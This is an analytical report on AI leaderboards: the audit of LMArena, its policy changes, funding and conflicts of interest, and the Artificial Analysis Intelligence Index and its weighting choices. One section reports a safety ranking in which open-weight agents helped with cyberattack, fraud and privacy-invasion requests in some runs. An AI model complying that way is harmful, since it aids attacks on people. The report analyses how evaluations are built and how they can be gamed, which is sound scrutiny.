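| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
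|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. This corresponds to about 200 Arena points if human voters would choose as GPT-4o did. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so random variation in the choice of prompts cannot explain the increase. But the auditors trained on each mixture only once, and a repeat run could have scored a few points higher or lower. MMLU accuracy fell slightly with 30% Arena data and mostly recovered with 70%, which suggests that the training helped with Arena-like prompts and not with general knowledge.

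LMArena objected that ArenaHard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena" because it is a fixed test with a machine judge and no human votes. LMArena is right that nobody measured a gain on the live leaderboard. But when it introduced ArenaHard, it promoted the test as a cheap substitute for the leaderboard and reported 89.1% agreement with its own rankings for a set of 20 leading models. Dismissing the test as unrepresentative when a critic uses it is a little inconsistent with that.

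The objection still has some merit, because ArenaHard may overstate the progress of a model trained on similar material even if it ranks existing models much as human voters do. This could happen if the training teaches habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The auditors cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings, but Arena had warned that a common measure of rank correlation can be unreliable because it ignores the uncertainty in the rankings.

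A larger weakness is that the experiment compares training on some Arena data with training on none. By April 2025 Arena had publicly released more than 1.5 million prompts, so even a provider with no special access could have trained on many of them. The complaint about unequal access concerns the extra data that large providers receive through their APIs, which is more recent and more plentiful. Measuring that advantage would require training one model on the public prompts and another on the public and private prompts together, which the auditors did not do. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena-style data raises a model's Arena score, but it does not show how much more OpenAI or Google benefited than a small laboratory using the public data.

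### How often users repeat themselves

Recent prompts would be especially valuable if users asked the same things month after month. Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues instead used 197,217 single-question conversations from Cohere's API records, covering November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March.

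Repetition between months was less common. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. The figure rises to 9% with near-copies, which the auditors identified by comparing numerical representations of the prompts' meanings. Cohere saw only the prompts that went to its own models, so a provider with more traffic would probably find more repeats.

Memorising old prompts would bring a modest benefit at this rate. If a provider used them to raise its win rate from 50% to 60% on the 9% of prompts that are repeated, its overall win rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, which would add about 6 points to its Arena score. A provider can gain more than that by chance from testing ten identical variants.

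Fresh prompts may be more useful for showing what users are starting to ask. The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. The share in Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A provider that watched its own API traffic could adjust the languages in its training data as these changes happened, while one that relied on published files had to wait for the next release.

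### How many models disappeared

Arena also decides when a model stops receiving prompts. Singh and colleagues treated a public model as inactive if it averaged ten or fewer battles, presumably per day (the paper does not give the unit), between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By this standard, 205 of the 243 public models were inactive, but Arena's code listed only 47 as deprecated. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently deprecated, meaning that Arena had cut their sampling rates to nearly zero without telling anyone.

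That description seems to be wrong for some of them. The two counts add up to 252, more than the number of models, so at least nine models must be in both. The audit's percentages suggest a larger overlap. It reports that 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models were inactive. With about 119, 83 and 41 models in those groups, that makes about 205 inactive models, including those on Arena's official list. The audit also reports that 86.6% of open-weight and 87.8% of fully open-source models were silently removed, and that these two groups made up 64% of all silent removals. That works out at about 170 models removed without notice, still more than three times the number Arena had listed.

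Proprietary and open-weight models differed more in how often Arena announced their removal than in how often it removed them. Arena had officially listed about 30% of proprietary models and 2.4% of open-weight ones as retired, assuming these figures are rates within each group, which is the only reading that fits the totals. More than a third of the inactive proprietary models had therefore been formally retired, compared with almost none of the inactive open-weight ones. One possible reason is that companies shut down old versions of their proprietary models, which forces Arena to remove them, whereas a downloadable model can stay online indefinitely while Arena shows it less and less.

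The gap in removal rates alone is weak evidence that open models were treated unfairly. About 24 of 119 proprietary models were still active, compared with 14 or 15 of 124 open models. If licence had no effect on removal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. Open models may also have been older or weaker on average. Singh and colleagues did not compare models of similar age and score, which a fair test would require.

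Arena's rules at the time were also hard to apply. After 3,000 votes, Arena could retire a model if there were two newer ones in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. Arena did not define a series, and the "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition was enough. Prices were hard to compare because they differ between hosting companies and Arena often hosted the models for free. The auditors found silently deprecated models that met neither condition.

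Some models may have almost stopped appearing in battles without anyone deciding to remove them. Arena receives a limited number of votes a day and gives extra battles to the top ten models and to new ones, including private variants. When a provider adds a dozen private variants, older public models probably get fewer battles.

LMArena promised in its reply to mark retired models, and it kept the promise. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena said that from 15 June 2025 it would publicly list models retired from battles, and Arena now directs readers to such a list on GitHub. But Arena only has to list models it has formally retired, not those it still nominally offers but almost never shows, so what the auditors call silent deprecation remains possible. Readers could check for it if Arena published each model's sampling rate.

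### What removals could do to the ranking

Removing a model can change other models' scores as well as its own, because the Bradley-Terry calculation assumes that conditions stay constant. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles were of the first kind, and most in the next 1,000 were of the second. They ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with model D removed halfway.

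A simplified version, with only task 1 in the first half and only task 2 in the second, is easy to work out by hand from the win probabilities. The table gives each model's share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, and its resulting rank.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both halves, nobody removed | Both halves, D removed halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% | 58% (1st) | 55% (2nd) |
| B | 72% | 40% | 56% (2nd) | 59% (1st) |
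| C | 53% | 30% | 42% (4th) | 46% (3rd) |
| D | 27% | 63% | 45% (3rd) | 27% (4th) |

Model D does badly on task 1 and well on task 2, so removing it early leaves it with a record based on its worst results. B and C rise because they miss task 2 battles against D, which they would have lost 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. A falls because it would have won 80% of its task 2 battles against D. All four ranks change, although no model got better or worse at either task. In the auditors' version, too, removing D raised B and C and lowered A and D.

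The auditors treat the ranking without removals as the true one, but that ranking gives equal weight to a mix of prompts that users have since abandoned. On task 2 alone, the order would be A, D, B, C. Even if every model stayed in battles forever, old votes would still influence the scores.

The simulation also uses extreme numbers. B beats D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, equivalent to a swing of more than 600 points on Arena's scale. With only four models, removing one takes away a third of each remaining model's opponents. Singh and colleagues showed that the language of Arena's prompts changed and that most models stopped appearing, the two conditions for the problem, but they did not show that any real model's rank had changed as a result.

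Later evidence suggests that such changes were small, at least in 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But when users picked a winner, they favoured the stronger model as often as before. In 2024 the stronger model's share of these votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so the average drift between January and August was probably less than 2 points in either direction.

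If the changing prompts had reversed many contests, as they do for B and D in the simulation, the stronger model's share should have moved towards one half. A few specialised models could still have gained or lost a lot without changing the average much. Chen and colleagues could follow a pair only while Arena kept showing both models, so their data cannot be used to tell how a removed model would have done later. Their votes end in August 2024, before the period in which the auditors counted inactive models.

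### Could the leaderboard split in two?

The auditors also worry that removals might leave two groups of models with no battles between them, and so no evidence of how the groups compare. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models known strengths and simulated 2,000 battles between them. The calculation recovered the correct order when any two models could meet, but put four of the seven in the wrong place when the researchers restricted the pairings.

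The auditors say only that Arena's network of battles could "potentially" split. They do not report checking whether it had split by then, although they had enough data to do so, with almost 2 million real battles that named both models. The public records suggest that it had not split. In the votes up to August 2024, which covered 129 models, Bakshi and colleagues found 2,650 pairs of models with at least 50 decisive votes per pair. That is an average of 41 such pairings per model, and 128 suitably placed pairings would be enough to connect all the models.

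Arena's models are also unlikely to split into unconnected groups later, because Arena compares new models with those already on the site. A split would require every established model to leave before being compared with any newcomer. Frequent removals are more likely to make comparisons between old and new models less precise. If a model from 2023 and one from 2025 are connected only through three others, the comparison has four links, and independent errors of 10 points in each would combine to about 20 points. This mainly affects readers who use Arena's scores to measure progress over several years, since current models are compared directly and largely avoid the problem.

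## Arena since the audit: new rules, and revenue from the companies it ranks

Before publishing the audit, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes they called urgent. Arena called some of the suggestions "quite constructive" and has since rewritten its policy several times. It has also started selling evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, so some of the changes would now cost it money.

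### The five recommendations

| What the audit asked for | Arena's reply in 2025 | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | No commitment | Arena shares private results with the provider alone |
| Set a public cap on private variants, for example three at a time | No cap; providers may test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints" | The same, still without a number |
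| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models | No commitment | The reasons for removal don't mention licences |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Arena gives the best models extra battles to please users | "Typically uniform" sampling of public models, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena will mark retired models | A public list of formally retired models |

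Arena has adopted only the proposed list of removed models, and only in part. Singh and colleagues wanted the list to include models that Arena still nominally offers but rarely shows. They also suggested a regular report, perhaps quarterly, on every model tested or removed and how often each appeared.

Arena's rule against retraction covers only public models. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. In its FAQ, Arena argues that AI companies always try many versions privately, and that its site lets the public influence which ones are released. That is a decent reason to let people use unreleased models, but it doesn't explain why the scores should stay secret after the launch, when the provider has less to lose.

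Unsuccessful private variants stay hidden permanently. The mid-2025 policy allowed Arena to release votes on models that had never reached the leaderboard, but only under the label "anonymous", so readers could not have used the votes to count any company's variants.

The audit's summary suggests a limit of three variants at a time, but its fuller discussion calls for a limit on each model launch. Under a limit of three at a time, a provider could still test 27 variants in nine rounds and release the best. If the variants were identical, picking the top scorer of 27 would gain an average of 2.00 standard errors from luck. A limit of three per launch would reduce that gain to 0.85.

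Arena's own "constraints" are probably loose. In September 2025 LMArena reported more than 2 million votes a month. Giving 27 variants 3,000 votes each would take 81,000 votes, about 4% of that monthly total, although the share would be larger on any single leaderboard. The policy's rules on battles cap private variants at 40% of all appearances, but the cap applies to them as a group, so one provider could use all of it.

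Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena retire the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each licence group once the scores had settled. This would equalise removal rates across the groups, but if open models were weaker on average, Arena would retire some proprietary models while keeping open ones that voters liked less. Arena's current policy gives three example reasons for retiring a model: the public can no longer use it, a newer version exists, or several providers offer something cheaper and strictly better. This avoids the confusing "and/or" of the old rule. But these are only examples, and Arena also reserves a general right to retire models, so it is hard to see what removal would break the rule.

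### What a provider now has to promise

Arena has published two versions of its policy since the spring of 2026, one dated 30 April and one undated. The undated version is almost certainly newer, because it has rules for agent mode, in which models carry out tasks for users. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, dates the launch of agent mode to about a month before Arena's revenue milestone in June.

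The newer version limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" available to the global public, so a model sold in only a few countries should not qualify. It also no longer lets the provider of a public model choose the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. A provider could have used that prompt to make answers more appealing to voters.

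Both versions allow a provider to get a public score before its model is generally available, as long as visitors can already use the model in Arena's direct chat. To qualify, the provider must

- announce publicly that the model will be generally available within two weeks of the score's release,
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and
- keep the model accessible for at least 30 days.

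If the provider breaks one of these promises, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A provider could still advertise a high rank for up to two weeks before customers could buy the model, but anyone could try it on Arena during that time, which was apparently not true of the experimental Maverick.

The written confirmation requirement looks like a response to Maverick, but it applies only to this kind of early release. Meta published Maverick's weights on launch day, so the model would have qualified under the open-weights rule, which doesn't require confirmation. Arena may still ask for it in such cases. The policy doesn't commit Arena to checking whether any confirmation is true.

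Arena could do that by comparing votes from before and after the release. With 2,000 votes in each period, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 11 points. A gap of more than about 22 points would be hard to explain by chance, and Arena could investigate.

The label for scores that rely on private testing has become broader but less informative. In 2025 Arena promised to mark a score "provisional" if more than ten models were tested in parallel before the release, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Arena now applies the label "preliminary" to every model tested anonymously before release, which is an improvement. But its policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label, or whether Arena then discards the old ones. Unlike the original label, the new one also doesn't show whether more than ten models were tested.

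Arena now promises to release less vote data than it did in 2025. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised that from 1 July 2025 it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, "so the leaderboard can be reproduced". In the 2026 versions, it promises only "a fraction" of the data, which is a serious loss for auditors.

### From research project to $3.1 billion company

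On 17 April 2025, about two weeks before the audit appeared, Arena's founders announced that they were starting a company. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) gives the company's name as Arena Intelligence Inc. LMArena said in the announcement that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations for developing their models.

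In an interview for Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found the team at Berkeley, then gave them grants and set up a legal entity before they had decided to start a business. Sequoia, another venture capital firm, also gave a grant. Angelopoulos said the founders had considered staying in academia or becoming a non-profit, but thought neither would bring in enough money.

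The company has since raised $450 million in three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | Felicis, Kleiner Perkins, Laude Ventures, Lightspeed, The House Fund |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Laude Ventures, LDVP, Lightspeed, The House Fund |
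| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, The House Fund, Salesforce Ventures, Dell Technologies Capital, 01 Advisors, Endeavor Catalyst, AMP PBC, QuantumLight |

LMArena's own announcement lists the investors in the first round, and the data company Surge AI gives the valuation. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), published by Arena's law firm, Cooley, gives the January figures, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures.

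Several of these investors also own stakes in companies that Arena ranks. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025, and Khosla Ventures invested early in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz led large rounds for Mistral and Thinking Machines. Salesforce Ventures has invested in Anthropic and in Cohere, where most of the auditors worked.

These investors own stakes in rival laboratories, so they have no common favourite, and there is no public evidence that any of them has influenced a ranking. But many would benefit if Arena's rules suited large, well-funded providers, which can make the most use of private testing.

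Arena's revenue comes mainly from AI Evaluations, which it launched in September 2025. By the turn of the year, its annualised revenue was $30 million, or about $2.5 million a month. Felicis wrote that Arena was on track for more than $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That was probably also an annual rate, because four months at $2.5 million come to only $10 million.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, or about $8.3 million a month. It adds that Arena's chief executive describes this revenue as consumption-based, not recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so a laboratory could spend millions one month and nothing the next.

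### What customers buy

AI Evaluations offers AI labs, other businesses and developers a detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models. Customers also receive representative samples of the feedback, and their contracts set a date for the results. A lab can use the service to find a model's weaknesses and improve it, and LMArena's launch post lists models "awaiting release" among those the service evaluates.

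The paid service therefore overlaps with private testing. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes the same laboratories as paying for private tests before release and then competing on the public leaderboard. Arena's policy doesn't mention a price, so it is unclear whether a provider can still test an unreleased model for free. It is also unclear what a paying customer gets beyond the private score and conversation data that the policy offers everyone. LMArena promised "flexible pricing" for open-weight models and non-profit institutions.

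Selling tests gives Arena a financial reason to keep rejecting the audit's proposals to cap private testing and publish every score. When university researchers ran private testing as a service, a cap would have saved them work. If laboratories now pay according to how much they test, a cap of three variants would reduce sales. Publishing every score would probably do the same, because a company is less likely to pay for a test if the public will see a bad result. Arena rejected both proposals before it had a product to sell, so money can't have been its original reason.

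Arena also pays the laboratories it ranks, some of which are its customers, to run their models for its visitors. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that Arena gets only the "standard enterprise discounts" that any other customer would.

### The case for neutrality, and what outsiders can check

Arena's main defence is that nobody can pay to add a model to the public leaderboard or remove one. In Latent Space's summary, Angelopoulos calls the leaderboard a "charity" and a loss leader, meaning a free service that attracts people to the paid one. Users' votes decide the scores, and the software that turns the votes into a ranking is public. LMArena promised in its launch post to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

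The founders also argue that selling ranks would soon ruin their business, since laboratories value a high rank because buyers and journalists believe it. This is a reasonable argument that the company wouldn't sell ranks outright, but a weaker one that it wouldn't do small favours that nobody outside would notice, such as giving a customer's new model a few extra battles or listing it sooner.

Outsiders can check some of this by recalculating scores from the released votes, and they could measure sampling rates by repeating the 2025 crawl. With about 5,800 battles, the margin of error for a model that appears in 5% of them is about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough to notice if Arena showed one public model twice as often as another.

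It is harder to find out whether payment affects how Arena treats providers, because Arena doesn't publish a list of its customers. With that list, an auditor could compare how long paying and non-paying providers wait for a listing and how often their models appear. Without it, even a clear difference between two providers could have a cause other than payment, such as one model being newer.

Angelopoulos also said little about the tests in the audit. When asked about the paper, he called it unscientific and repeated Arena's earlier complaint about the paper's count of open models. He added that "we can't disclose all of the details" of Meta's private testing. Such confidentiality is normal between a company and its customers, but awkward for a company that promises the public a transparent ranking.

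### The objection to taking the laboratories' money

In *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a TechCrunch podcast episode, Bellan (2026) asked Arena's founders how they could stay neutral when the companies they rank are "also their backers". The episode's description mentions money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the three is on the published lists of investors, so "backers" presumably means customers.

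Arena's investors saw the problem early, and *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) put "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" first in its list of the company's challenges. Sacra argues that even the appearance of bias could hurt Arena, because it needs both its visitors and its customers to trust its method.

The promise that nobody can buy a score also doesn't cover the advantage a laboratory can gain by paying for detailed feedback from Arena's users. The laboratory can learn what those users like and adjust its next model to suit them. If that model then wins more battles, every vote is genuine and the score is correct, but a rival that couldn't afford the feedback didn't have the same chance to prepare. Arena would reply that better feedback makes better models, which is true to the extent that its voters want what other users want.

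The size of Arena's conflict of interest depends on how much of its revenue comes from each customer, which Arena hasn't published. If hundreds of businesses provided most of it, Arena could displease one laboratory with little financial risk, but if five laboratories did, losing one would cut its income substantially, especially since none of the income is recurring.

### Surge AI and the quality of the votes

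Surge AI argues that Arena's voters are bad judges. Its staff looked at 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the user preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge argues that unpaid visitors skim the answers for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over accuracy.

Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells evaluations by its own paid workers. It also chose and judged the votes itself. Its claim that Arena has "no quality control" is too strong, because Arena filters out suspicious voting patterns and can correct scores for length and formatting. The voters are also not simply random internet users, if Angelopoulos is right that a quarter of them work in software.

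A ranking can still be correct when many votes are careless. Suppose careful voters prefer the better of two models 60% of the time, but 40% of all voters click at random. The better model then wins 56% of battles, and its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 42, but it stays ahead. Careless votes can reverse the order if they favor the same kind of answer. If the weaker model writes longer answers and the careless voters choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the better model wins only 48% of battles and ranks lower.

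Surge's examples and the Maverick battles both suggest that careless voters have similar preferences. This weakens the claim that Arena is neutral because users decide. An operator can count every vote honestly and still produce a ranking that favours providers who have learned what careless voters like, and Arena sells some of the information that would help them learn it.

### The Alignment Index and a safety ranking

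Arena released a new ranking, the Alignment Index, with its October 2026 funding announcement. The index is meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real use. Arena is responsible for deciding which values count, what a deviation is and how serious each one is, whereas it can answer complaints about its chat leaderboard by saying that users chose the winners. It makes these decisions while earning money from companies that want to look safe.

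A ranking of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) that Arena published on 3 December 2026 gives a better idea of the choices involved. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection, and had other AI models judge whether the agent had helped.

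On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did best, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, at 44.2%. Counting a request as a failure if the agent complies at least once in five attempts raises the average to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate to 68.3%. Both measures are valid, and the operator decides which one to headline. The operator also decides how to score an agent that starts a dangerous task and then refuses to continue. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused after it had already used a tool once.

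These scores don't use human votes, so readers have to trust Arena's selection of requests and its AI judges. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Arena and Thinking Machines, whose model ranked first. Nothing suggests that the investments affected the result, and every model was given the same 735 requests.

The choice of models matters more, because Arena tested no closed ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which reportedly pay Arena, are therefore missing from the ranking. The reason may be practical, since Arena can run open-weight models on its own machines. 凤凰网科技 reports that Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models next, using the same method. If one of Arena's biggest customers does badly, outsiders can see whether Arena publishes that score as readily as it published MiniMax's.

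## Artificial Analysis: an index whose operator chooses the tests

Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, decides which abilities matter and how much weight each one gets, whereas on Arena's chat leaderboard users decide which answer is better. George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith started the site as a side project and launched it in January 2024. Model makers now quote their place on the index when they announce new models.

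### What goes into the number

The index is a weighted average of nine test scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

index = Σ w_t × score_t,

where w_t is the weight of test t. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights in its methodology.

| Category | Test | Weight | Content | Hidden questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks from simulated office projects | Yes |
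| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 tasks in business software | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks on long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to real open-source programs | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 tasks at a computer's command line | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 research tasks at the command line | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems | Yes |
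| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 factual questions | Yes, apart from a public sample |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 expert questions | No |

The company wrote two of the tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of the index. It took others from businesses such as Surge AI (GDP.pdf) and Cognition (FrontierCode). It runs all the models itself because laboratories test their own models in flattering ways. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith gives the example of Google, which used 32 worked examples per topic to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on MMLU.

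The methodology is unusually detailed. It includes prompts, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for retrying after a technical failure. It also reveals how many small decisions go into the total. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces a chess-style rating instead of a percentage, and the company converts it with

score = 100 × (rating − 500) / 2,000,

limited to between 0 and 100. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5.

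When the company adds a model, it freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the index, but the rating on the model's page can change later. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that the published values may therefore not add up exactly to the official total.

A panel of three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grades much of AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce any bias a judge has towards models from its own family. If such a bias exists, the panel spreads the benefit across those three laboratories, while Meta and Moonshot AI, which have no judge on the panel, get none.

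Hill-Smith said the company repeats its tests until the index is accurate to within about one point at 95% confidence. That margin covers variation between runs of the same questions, but not variation from the choice of questions. Tests with fewer than 150 tasks make up 70% of the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, a 60% pass rate has a standard error of up to 5.9 percentage points. Using different but equally suitable tasks in this test alone could therefore easily move a model's index score by more than a point.

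### How two models can swap places without changing

Suppose an index has three tests, and two models get these scores:

| | Coding | Office work | Science | Index with weights 40/40/20 | Index with weights 30/30/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 30 | 58 | 51 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Model A leads by 3 points under the old weights and trails by 4 under the new ones. B overtakes A once science counts for more than about 29% of the index, if coding and office work share the rest. Replacing a test can also reverse the ranking. If the operator kept the old weights but switched to a harder office test, on which A scored 40 and B still scored 50, A's index score would fall to 50 and B's would stay at 55.

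One tie on the index depends on how its operator weights the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports the same score for Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Muse Ember answered only 21.1% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, against 34.7% for Haiku, but it declined to answer 64% of them and so made fewer false claims. The index gives accuracy 10% of the total weight and avoiding false answers 5%. If accuracy had the whole 15%, Haiku would lead by about a point and a half. The present weights might suit a buyer who needs a model to decline rather than answer wrongly better than one who needs facts.

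### Kimi K3.1 Pro loses fourth place

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and fourth place on version 4.3.2 of the index. Version 5 replaced version 4.3.2 on 27 October, and Kimi dropped to 46 points. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) ranked it ninth.

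Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests, revised three and added two, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Four tests, with 35% of the weight, stayed the same. The company said the year's revisions were meant to make tasks more realistic, give the best models more room to improve and leave less opportunity for gaming. The share of the index with hidden questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%.

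The four days between Kimi's release and the new version are not evidence that Artificial Analysis aimed the change at Kimi, because the revision was already under way. On 4 September, seven weeks before Kimi's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that it had been working on version 5 for months and that the hidden share would rise. It gave no date and did not list the new tests. But while version 4.3.2 was still in use, Kimi's page on the site already showed Terminal-Bench-Science and an earlier version of FrontierCode as new tests, and marked SciCode, which was later removed, as "under review".

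However, the company does choose when to update the index. In the September announcement it said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches. A published calendar of revisions would make it easier for outsiders to rule out favouritism.

Other models moved too. The older scores for named models in this table come from Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

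| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| Best model with weights already released | about 46 | 32 | about −14 |

The last row may compare two different models. Its older figure comes from Pearl, who quotes The Decoder as reporting that the best open model was 12 points behind the leader before Kimi arrived. Still, Kimi's score fell less than the best score among models that people could already download.

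Artificial Analysis summed this up by saying that the "open weights gap" had widened from 3 points to 12. Those figures count Kimi as open-weight, although nobody could yet download it and its page on the same site classed it as proprietary. If we count only released weights, the gap grew from 12 points to 26.

### Why Kimi fell

Four new or revised tests account for nearly all of Kimi's 12-point deficit to Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from a Chinese news report, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), and the rest of the scores come from Artificial Analysis.

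| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Pearl links the fall to the hidden questions. They can explain only part of it, because the first two tests in the table are public and contribute almost 7 of the 12 points. A model that did well on familiar questions can still score poorly on a public test if the test is new, as Terminal-Bench-Science was.

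Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese laboratories and said they had not prioritized mathematics and science. Moonshot's own figures support this. Its launch table, reproduced in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), gave Kimi 38.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63.3 for Opus and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot had therefore published Kimi's biggest weakness before version 5 gave it any weight. Kimi had the best score of any model on the index on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the general command-line test. Its FrontierCode score was about the same as that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so Chinese models were not the only ones that were weak there.

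The choice of questions also widened one of these gaps. The CritPt subset leaves out 30 of 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. If Opus and Kimi both solved all 30, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 9 points instead of 16. Dropping problems that everyone solves is a sensible way to separate the leaders, but it makes the others look further behind.

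Scores on the index had shifted before. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the previous model, Kimi K3, 57 points in July, and by October Franzen was reporting 44 for it. VentureBeat reported that the change to version 4.0 in January lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. A score therefore means little without its version number. Along with version 5, the company launched a separate Progress Index to track improvement on one continuous scale.

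### One model or several

The index may also compare single models with systems of several models, because a closed service, unlike an open-weight entry, may send different requests to different models without telling anyone.

Routing could make a large difference to a score. Suppose one model solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of science tasks, and another does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. A service that sends coding tasks to the first model and science tasks to the second would score 80%.

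The operator could answer that the index ranks services. That is a good answer for a company choosing a service, since the company gets the benefit of the routing. The answer is weaker when people use the index to judge how far open models lag behind closed ones, because part of the gap could come from the routing. Someone could also put a router in front of several open models, but the index would normally test those models one at a time.

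Disclosure would solve much of the problem. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leading entry as "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)", so readers could see that a second model was involved. Outsiders have no reliable way to detect routing that a provider does not disclose.

### Ranked before the public can use it

Claude Fable 5 was also unavailable when it held first place that June, as Artificial Analysis noted. In September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that the third-place version was in limited preview for Meta's partners. On 28 October, a day after version 5 of the index appeared, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points while open only to selected users. Google mentioned the rank in the second sentence of its announcement.

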